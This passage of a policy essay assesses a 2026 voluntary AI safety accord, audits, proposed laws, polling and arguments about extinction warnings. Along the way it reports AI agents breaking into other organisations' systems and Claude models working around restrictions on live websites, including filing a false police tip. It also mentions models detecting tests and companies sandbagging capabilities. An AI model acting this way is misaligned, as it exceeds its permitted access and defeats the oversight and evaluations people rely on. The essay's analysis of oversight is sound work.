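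The breaches alone don't easily explain the timing of the White House's action, since three companies had already disclosed them by early August. Before it acted, there were more disclosures, Coxon resigned, polls showed wide public concern, and the midterm elections came within five weeks. Republicans also faced local anger about data centres, which Trump and the executives discussed at the same meeting. The warnings probably added to the pressure, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the election.

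The warnings mattered more directly in Congress. When Sanders promised his bill, he cited AI developers' own statements about the danger. The bill deals with the same subject Coxon had written about.

OpenAI's conduct suggests that incidents can change a company's behaviour when warnings do not. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's agents started breaking into other organisations' systems. The company rewrote its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios. On 28 September, the day before the accord, it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

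### Four layers and no legal force

The signatories were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The document is one page of text followed by a page of signatures.

Officials met the companies again on 3 December and agreed on the first dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them, and they fit the accord's four layers like this:

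| Layer | What the company should do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including hacking, biological and chemical risks | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
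| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes problems | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

Large listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, with bookkeeping controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and a board committee. But a financial auditor compares the accounts with published rules that apply to every such company, and can face penalties for approving false ones. An auditor under the accord will start with standards that the audited company writes for itself. The accord's dates also allow the company to hire the auditor a month before those standards exist.

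Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but the accord creates no new legal duty or penalty. The Federal Trade Commission could still use existing law against deceiving consumers to pursue a company that made false claims about its audits. It would be much harder to punish a company that quietly failed to finish an audit. The commission's chairman also serves under a president who wants the industry to police itself.

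Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported in October that the Director of National Intelligence would lead a new task force that includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The task force agreed on the December dates. The White House has published those dates, but not its August framework for testing models.

The odd name comes from a separate executive order that Trump signed on 29 September. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents and communications. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the legal definition stays the same. The change still makes the debate harder to follow, because researchers reserve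 "superintelligence" for systems that do not yet exist, while federal agencies now use almost the same word for existing AI, such as the chatbot that helps people apply for passports. As a result, a proposal to ban superintelligence can be mistaken for a proposal to ban all AI.

### What became of the promises of 2023

The White House had already collected similar promises on 21 July 2023, when President Biden announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test models before release, protect unreleased parameters, share information about risks, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, and develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

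In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model parameters was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those eleven may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, so outsiders could not tell whether they had kept the promise.

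The companies had intended the commitments to last until regulations covered the same issues. Three months after the deal, Biden's executive order made part of it mandatory, but that requirement ended when Trump revoked the order.

The 2026 accord improves on its predecessor by providing for compliance checks, first inside the company and then by an outside auditor. The auditor can ask for internal records, whereas Wang and colleagues had to work from public documents. The accord is weaker on openness. In 2023 the companies promised to report to the public, but the accord's auditor reports to a committee of the board, and no published account of the text mentions a duty to tell anyone else. The accord also sets no condition that a model must meet before release.

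### What an outside auditor can find

One outside review published this autumn shows what such an audit might achieve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was correct. But it agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because it trusted Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

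METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and they led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the best argument for outside audits, since nobody could have learned it from published documents. But if a model is judged safe mainly because it can't do enough damage, that judgment no longer applies once the developer trains a more capable one, so a yearly audit could be out of date for most of the year.

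No rule made Anthropic's next release depend on METR's review, so the review had no effect comparable to that of a financial audit, which gives an opinion that banks and investors act on. Under the accord, a board that received such a review would have to decide for itself whether "low risk, for the wrong reasons" was good enough.

Anthropic's report of 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, suggests what an auditor should look for. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

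In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. The police heard about the incident two months later and called the delay "unacceptable". An auditor could measure such delays across many incidents, and count how many incidents the company's monitoring caught and how many came to light some other way. These figures would be more informative about the controls than a description. The case also exposes a gap in the accord, because it concerns frontier models and Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models.

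Direct testing gives an auditor limited evidence about rare failures. If a model completes n independent runs without an unauthorised action, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. A hundred clean runs rule out a rate above about 3%, and ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000. Even that rate may be too high for a popular product, since a million runs a day would produce about a thousand unauthorised actions. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, and models can increasingly detect tests. Records of a model's real use are therefore more informative about rare failures than any test an auditor could practically run, but only the developer has them.

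### The binding alternatives

Two bills in Congress would legally require some of what the signatories promised or the people who issued the warnings asked for, but neither has passed.

The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill from July, is close to the accord in substance but would make yearly audits compulsory for large developers. It would also require a licence for organisations that continuously evaluate the very largest developers, so a company could not just choose the most lenient consultant. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model, whereas the accord gives no one outside a company the power to stop a release.

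Critics object most to the bill's limits on state law. A licensed evaluator would also still depend on fees from the company it judges, and few organisations have the skill to do the work. Opponents of AI regulation would argue that continuous evaluation slows American developers while Chinese ones carry on. Given his remarks in September, Trump might well veto the bill.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine objects that the bill would criminalize existing AI. If the precursor traits are broad enough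 to catch a dangerous system early, they may also cover products that millions of people already use.

Sponsors can answer that objection by redrafting the list, but two other problems are harder to fix. First, a ban in one country would leave foreign developers free to continue, and Congress cannot by itself create the international inspections that Barnett considers necessary for any reliable limit. Second, regulators would need a test that can identify a superintelligent system before a developer finishes building it. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. That is closer to what Anthropic warned about in June, but companies already use AI for much of their research, so someone would have to decide when assistance becomes self-improvement.

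Still, the ban addresses the danger that Coxon and Hubinger described, whereas the accord and the FRONTIER Act mostly leave it to the companies' judgement. Much of the disagreement over the two bills comes from different estimates of that danger, which better drafting won't change. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction within a decade will not find yearly audits adequate, while someone who thinks the chance is negligible will see no reason to give up the benefits of better AI.

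### Statements abroad

Governments elsewhere have also responded mostly with declarations. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight.

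China's economic planning agency said in November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. That month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay weakens the common argument that Beijing would never discuss limits, although it is not a policy.

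The most practical and most modest step was an agreement between the United States and China to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, made during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. It would not slow anyone's AI development, and Trump said he hadn't wanted to cooperate with China, because the United States was ahead.

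### Substitute for law or first step

Many people close to the administration treat the accord as an alternative to law. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, also sees the accord as an alternative to law, but he told Rugaber and colleagues that only liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

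The accord can instead be read as a step toward law. Its text says that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, and Amodei called it only "a start". California legislators have already followed this path, writing SB 53 after the big developers were routinely publishing safety frameworks. Auditors hired this winter could find out which checks work before Congress makes any compulsory. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defends the accord's balance for a different reason, saying that companies also need freedom to improve safety itself.

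So far the evidence supports the first reading, because the president rejected binding limits on the same day he signed the accord. That could change without his agreement if the audits produce standards that the new House can copy. The companies' lobbying will be better evidence of their intentions than their signatures. A company that accepts an auditor under the accord but fights the audit clause in the FRONTIER Act is using the voluntary audit to avoid a mandatory one.

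The accord does best on the fourth of the five tests, whether a measure addresses the risk in the warnings. It covers biological and chemical dangers and alignment as well as hacking, so it is much broader than the order that took Fable 5 offline. But it leaves out the speed of development, which was the main subject of the warnings in June, July and September.

On the first test, the companies know in advance which layers they must build, but each will decide for itself what counts as passing. A developer in Anthropic's position in June would still have no published rule for when a bypass is serious enough to withdraw a model. The second test, whether reasons and evidence are on record, depends on boards that may keep every report to themselves. METR published its review with the sensitive examples removed, so the boards could do the same with their reports.

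Coverage, the third test, is wider than in June but incomplete. Six companies signed, but two of the largest American technology companies did not, and no Chinese developer is involved. On the fifth test, a company that dislikes the accord does not need to appeal because it can ignore it. The accord lasts only as long as the signatories and the president remain interested, and people outside the companies have no way to enforce it. California may become an exception, because a large developer that writes the accord's controls into the safety framework it must publish under SB 53 could face a penalty for breaking them.

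## What sudden interventions do to belief in the warnings

The accord, and any law that replaces it, will last only if enough people keep believing that the danger deserves attention. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls on 12 June and lifted them 18 days later. An episode like that could persuade people that the warnings were right, or that someone had panicked.

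People often hold one of three beliefs without the others: that the risk is real, that the person giving the warning is honest, and that government can handle the danger. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% therefore had this concern and also distrusted the leaders, many of whom say they share it. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, 13% said yes and 74% said no.

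One intervention can move the three beliefs in different directions. Suppose officials take a model offline, publish no evidence and restore it within three weeks. A newspaper reader might conclude that the officials had seen something frightening, that the company should never have released the model, and that nobody in the government knew how to respond. She would then believe more strongly in the risk and trust the company and the government less.

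### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The numbers below are invented.

An observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is severely dangerous. She expects the government to shut down 60% of severely dangerous models and, because officials make mistakes, 20% of other models. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be severely dangerous, and the government would shut down 60 of those and 180 of the other 900. When she hears of a shutdown, she should therefore raise her estimate to 60 out of 240, or 25%.

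The government then reverses itself quickly, and nobody reports any harm. She thinks a shutdown would end this way 30% of the time if the model was severely dangerous and 90% of the time if it was not. That leaves 18 of the 60 dangerous models and 162 of the other 180, so her estimate falls back to 18 out of 180, or 10%.

Other observers can watch the same events and finish somewhere else, because they make different assumptions.

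| What the observer assumes | After the shutdown | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| The assumptions above | 25% | 10% |
| Politics drives both decisions, so each is equally likely whether or not the model is dangerous | 10% | 10% |
| A shutdown of a truly dangerous model would end this quietly only 5% of the time | 25% | 2% |
| Engineers can repair a dangerous model, so its shutdown would end this quietly 80% of the time | 25% | 23% |

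An observer who suspects that officials were retaliating against Anthropic learns nothing about the model from the order, but she may learn something about the officials. Suppose she began with a 50% chance that they were competent, and thinks that competent officials would reverse themselves this fast 20% of the time and incompetent ones 60% of the time. After the reversal, her belief in their competence falls to 25%, while her belief in the danger stays the same.

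### An official endorsement, later withdrawn

An order from an administration whose allies had mocked "doomers" could be more convincing than another warning from a company. Officials had no model to sell, and they might have seen classified evidence. But people who had given the warnings for years were cautious about claiming the order as a victory. In a post written soon after the order, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, who argued that a ban on superintelligence could come as suddenly as the export controls had. Yudkowsky could not tell whether the order would turn out well or badly. He disliked that it applied to only one company and expected somebody to overrule it, but he was glad that it weakened the idea that no government would dare give AI companies orders.

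Both men were mainly revising their view of what governments might do. The order offered little support for their view of the danger, because Lutnick's letter did not explain why the order was necessary and the administration's defenders talked about hacking. The administration was also relaxing controls on selling advanced chips to China. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, was baffled that the same government would let China buy the chips but stop British people from using the models.

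In September Trump contradicted whatever endorsement the order had given the warnings. R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* reports that he said "the robots will not be taking over" and called the whole thing "a hoax", although he added that "we have to be a little careful". Anyone who had come to fear AI more in June because the government seemed to fear it now had an equally good reason to fear it less.

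Trump also said that the existing criminal and civil justice system could catch any bad uses of AI. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, agrees, and points out that Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, had made a similar case for using current law. This claim concerns the third belief, that government can cope. It is plausible for fraud, defective products and many cyberattacks, but weak for the worst outcomes in the warnings, because courts mostly act after someone has been harmed.

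### What tornado warnings show about false alarms

People usually fear that a hasty shutdown will make the public stop listening to warnings, as the villagers did with the boy who cried wolf. Most of the useful evidence comes from tornado warnings, because forecasters issue many of them and can check each one. About three-quarters of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect.

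Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different proportions of warnings that were false alarms. Where that proportion was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people, other things being equal. They had records of deaths and injuries but not of what people did, so they had to infer that residents were ignoring the warnings.

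For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone within a month of each of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. In their model, a false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of acting. Yet respondents did not seem to know how often their local warnings were wrong. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, and their ratings did not predict whether they had acted. Only 11% of the sampled households responded, and the researchers advise "significant caution" about the result.

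A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), found no such effect. In its four surveys, with 4,162 participants in the southeastern United States, a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) offers some evidence that loss of trust could link false alarms to inaction. In its regional survey, people who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter, though they were answering about a hypothetical warning. Together, these studies make a cry-wolf effect plausible but leave its size very uncertain.

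Tornado warnings are very different from AI warnings. A tornado warning is over within an hour or so, and people in tornado country have also seen warnings come true. The June order was a single event, and outsiders still can't tell whether it was a hit or a false alarm. Marc Hyden, who wrote the R Street Institute article, compares the AI warnings to the supposed Mayan prophecy about 2012. Any list of past predictions that the world would end can contain only failures, however good or bad the forecasters were, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. The list is a fair reason to start with a low probability, but it is almost no help in judging the evidence behind the newest warning.

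Trainor and colleagues also asked people to explain what a false alarm was. About 41% described a reasonable forecast that did not come true. Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and a few of them called it a lie. People's descriptions did not predict how they acted in a storm, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice. The difference does suggest that Lutnick lost something by publishing no evidence, because if he was wrong about Fable 5, the public had no way to see that his mistake was reasonable.

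### When prevention looks like overreaction

A precaution that works can remove the evidence that it was needed. People now call this the prevention paradox, a term epidemiologists first used for measures that greatly benefit a population but do little for each person in it. The year 2000 computer bug is an example. Programmers spent years repairing software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Few important systems failed on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the danger had been imaginary.

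The last two rows of the table show the effect of allowing for a repair. Both observers raise their estimate to 25% when the shutdown comes. After a quiet July, the one who forgets that a repair may have worked drops to 2%, well below where she started, while the one who expects repairs to work hardly changes the estimate. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported bypass before Fable 5 came back, so a quiet July was likely whether or not the original gap was dangerous.

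Officials can't defend themselves by citing the paradox, though, because it would excuse any precaution after which nothing bad happened. They need independent evidence, such as a test of what a skilled attacker could have done with the bypass. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report is evidence against their case, at least for the examples in that report.

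Volcanic eruptions offer some hope that the public can judge a precaution fairly even when the disaster does not come. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a 2026 paper, notes that people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière to have been justified, although no major eruption followed. Failures to warn before eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand brought lasting criticism. The paper recommends that officials present an alert as a sign of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do, because people lose faith fastest when they take each alert as a prediction that then fails. A government order that a company must obey within hours is very different from a graded alert.

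### Party loyalty

People may also judge a warning by who is giving it. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Trump's hostility to the warnings could explain part of that gap, and so could a general dislike of technology billionaires on the left. The June order should have narrowed it, since a Republican administration was treating a model as a threat to national security. But the administration's supporters could easily see the order as a move against a company they already disliked, in which case they would have learned nothing about AI from it.

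The split is much narrower on policy. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill from Sanders and Casar to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported it. Poll questions that describe a bill in a sentence or two often draw favorable answers, and support might fall once voters had heard from both parties. Still, a nine-point gap is small for American politics, which suggests that conservatives who do not expect extinction may have other reasons to want AI slowed.

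### The price of candour

Anthropic said publicly that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and the government then restricted it, which may lead other companies to say less about their own models. Mowshowitz lists this among the order's downsides and quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who said, possibly as a joke, that OpenAI should now "sandbag" its next release, meaning make the model look weaker than it is.

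Companies can have a financial reason to hide a dangerous ability in their AI systems. Suppose a company that discloses one faces a 30% chance of losing a month of sales. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that somebody else finds out and officials impose the same loss. Keeping quiet then has a third of the expected loss of disclosing. To make disclosure the better choice, officials would have to make companies caught hiding an ability lose more than three months of sales, or be more lenient with companies that come forward.

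American aviation uses the gentler method. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and regulators generally waive penalties for people who promptly report unintentional violations. Anthropic had no comparable protection in June.

Companies are still disclosing incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported break-ins by their own models after June, and Anthropic reported more incidents in October. But the victims might have reported some of these anyway, and admitting an accident is different from announcing that a new model has a dangerous skill. Government testing makes such a skill harder to hide. Officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 because of what it could do, and OpenAI would have gained little by understating its abilities. The risk that companies will stay silent is therefore greatest for abilities that officials do not test for,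 which currently seem to include most of those related to loss of control.

### What the polls can show

None of these polls isolates the effect of the June shutdown. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest, with one survey from before the shutdown and one from after. The centre questioned 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. Because 1,241 people took part both times, their answers can be compared directly, without relying on two similar samples.

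The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65.4% to 67.9%. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so the change could easily be due to chance. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years went from 41.9% to 39.5%, which could also be due to chance. The survey could detect a large shift, because it found that opposition to new data centres in the respondent's area rose from 49% to 61%. If the shutdown changed general opinion of AI or its regulation, the effect was small or something else cancelled it. The centre did not ask about the shutdown itself or about extinction, so the survey could have missed a change in belief in catastrophe.

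For the same survey, the centre interviewed 652 people between 16 and 28 June, while Fable 5 was offline, and 668 between 7 and 19 July, after it had returned. Comparing the two groups would give a rough test of the reversal, but each has a margin of error of about five points, so only a gap of about seven points or more could be distinguished from sampling error.

Wording accounts for much of why the September polls look far more dramatic. Just before the shutdown, between 29 May and 3 June, a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In mid-September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a figure more than twice as high, and The Express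 Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) said about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. Quinnipiac's 73% came two weeks later. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can still see some risk of it and be somewhat concerned, so she could appear on different sides of these polls without changing her mind.

Poll questions asked repeatedly are a better guide, and they suggest a slower rise that began earlier. A 2023 YouGov poll found 46% of American adult citizens very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, and a later YouGov poll found that the share of Americans with this concern had grown since March 2025. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Data for Progress found 68% in favour of the pause and ban, but it released that result one day after Coxon resigned,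 so it must have done nearly all of its interviews before he resigned.

Other causes also affected opinion. Fortune (2026) reports that opinion turned against data centres in three separate trackers in February and March, months before the order. Gallup found that Americans' views of AI became less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years, and that young adults' views worsened most. An experiment would be a better way to measure the effect of a shutdown. One randomly chosen group could read about the order, another about the order and its reversal, and a third about neither. All three could then answer separate questions about the risk, the company and the government.

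Even a large effect on belief might not matter much to politicians. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but still ranked two other problems higher.

### "They asked for it"

In June, some people argued that Anthropic had no right to complain about being regulated, because it had described its models as dangerous and called for regulation. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, made the most careful version of this argument. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Sacks said that Anthropic had promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon and had championed the safeguards on Fable 5. He argued that the company was therefore responsible for fixing any hole in those safeguards, "big or small", and that playing the problem down did not fit its image as the safety company.

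Sacks has a point about consistency. A company that tells officials a capability is dangerous can expect them to take a failure of its safeguards seriously, and it can't be the only judge of how serious the failure is. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic should patch its own models. But he objects that every useful language model has holes in its safeguards, so a company required to close all of them, however small, would have to withdraw its model. Officials would have had to say how serious a hole must be to require action, and he noted that they had not asked OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.5, which he believed could find the same flaws.

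Mowshowitz answers the wider complaint by saying that someone who grumbles about a cold house has not invited anybody to burn it down. Ball made the same argument, calling regulation "a high-dimensional space" in which the administration had picked a very bad point. Anthropic had been fairly specific about what it wanted. On the night of the shutdown, it said in a statement that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts".

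Adam Thierer's reply is the most persuasive, because he agrees with much of the complaint. Thierer, a regular opponent of AI regulation, thought Anthropic had relentlessly encouraged Washington to control frontier models, and he understood why people would say it had brought the order on itself. But he called the order "truly outrageous" on its merits. He saw the order, the National Security Agency's new role and talk of the government taking shares in AI companies as parts of a pattern that was putting advanced computing under central political control.

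Ball was angrier about people who had changed their principles to suit the target. By his account, the investor Marc Andreessen had treated Biden's modest reporting rule as a mortal threat to American AI and then applauded worldwide controls on Anthropic's models. If that is accurate, Andreessen's reaction reflects his opinion of Anthropic and is weak evidence of whether the order was wise.

### Marketing and capture

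The suspicion that AI companies exaggerate danger to advertise their products is older than ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text, and held back the full version because people might use it for fake news, spam or impersonation. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, and people still cite it as a false alarm. The episode is also a small example of the prevention paradox, because nobody can show whether the nine-month delay gave anyone useful time to prepare.

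In October 2025 Sacks made a more serious charge, accusing Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or one company in it, bends the rules to its own advantage, for instance by supporting requirements that small competitors can't afford. The charge is hard to reconcile with what he said in June, because if Anthropic had been inflating the danger, a partial failure of its safeguards was less alarming than the administration claimed. Sacks could answer that Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, had changed the facts, but he would then be conceding that at least one of the company's frightening claims was true.

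In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the case from the left. He compares AI executives with the tobacco bosses who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies draw attention to enormous future dangers to make present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small and to make themselves seem the only ones qualified to manage the technology. His evidence is mostly about what executives and politicians did and when. Executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium in March 2023 but did not observe one. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and praised the companies' voluntary rules in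 the same speech. According to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act a few months later.

The European record is more mixed. EU lawmakers added the act's duties for powerful models while the warnings were at their loudest. The Commission later proposed delaying the rules on uses such as hiring, but not those duties. This fits Kayser-Bril's complaint that rules about present harms lose out, but not the idea that talk of extinction spares AI companies from regulation.

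Mowshowitz denies that Anthropic's warnings are hype or a scheme for regulatory capture, and a denial proves little. The companies' conduct is better evidence, though it is mixed. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought California's SB 1047, which would be odd if they wanted fear to produce regulation. But frightening claims about Mythos probably made it more attractive to governments and banks. Engineers could check the flaws that Mythos found, which is a better test of the claims than the companies' motives.

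### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction is convenient for technology executives whatever they privately believe. Writing for The Intercept six days after Coxon resigned, she points out that the executives were calling for a slowdown just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and the use of AI in classrooms. The argument is not new. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper, discusses an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

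Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

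The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about bias, misinformation and job losses did not consistently drop, as it should have if fear of catastrophe displaced other worries. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. Only the second experiment produced a result that favours the critics: people's rating of how serious immediate harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. It did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, where participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

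The order of public worries looks much the same elsewhere. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and happened to publish the results on the day of the shutdown. Losing jobs to AI was the most common fear in every state, shared by 64% of respondents. In Annenberg's survey, opposition to data centres grew by 12 points between the spring and the summer, a period that included Anthropic's warning about self-improving AI and the June order, so if executives were trying to distract the public from these concerns, they failed.

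Warnings of extinction may also be a weak way to get people to act. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran a preregistered trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On an index where environmental damage, the most motivating harm, scored 100, human extinction came last with 14. A campaigner could reasonably conclude that they would recruit more people by talking about present harms, and that a movement of people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction would be larger than one with either group alone.

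Reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from months of news coverage, and the public does not set ministers' agendas or decide which research gets funded. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to treat AI as human, makes this distinction and concludes that the experiments count against a simple theory of distraction in individuals but do not test institutions. A legislature has limited hours and staff, so the competition Lennard describes could be real there. Colorado weakened its law on discrimination by automated systems two months before members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, but lawsuits and lobbying explain the weakening at least as well as talk of extinction does. To test the theory properly, a researcher would have to follow the hearings, budgets and staff of several legislatures over some years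 and check whether work on present harms shrank where work on catastrophe grew.
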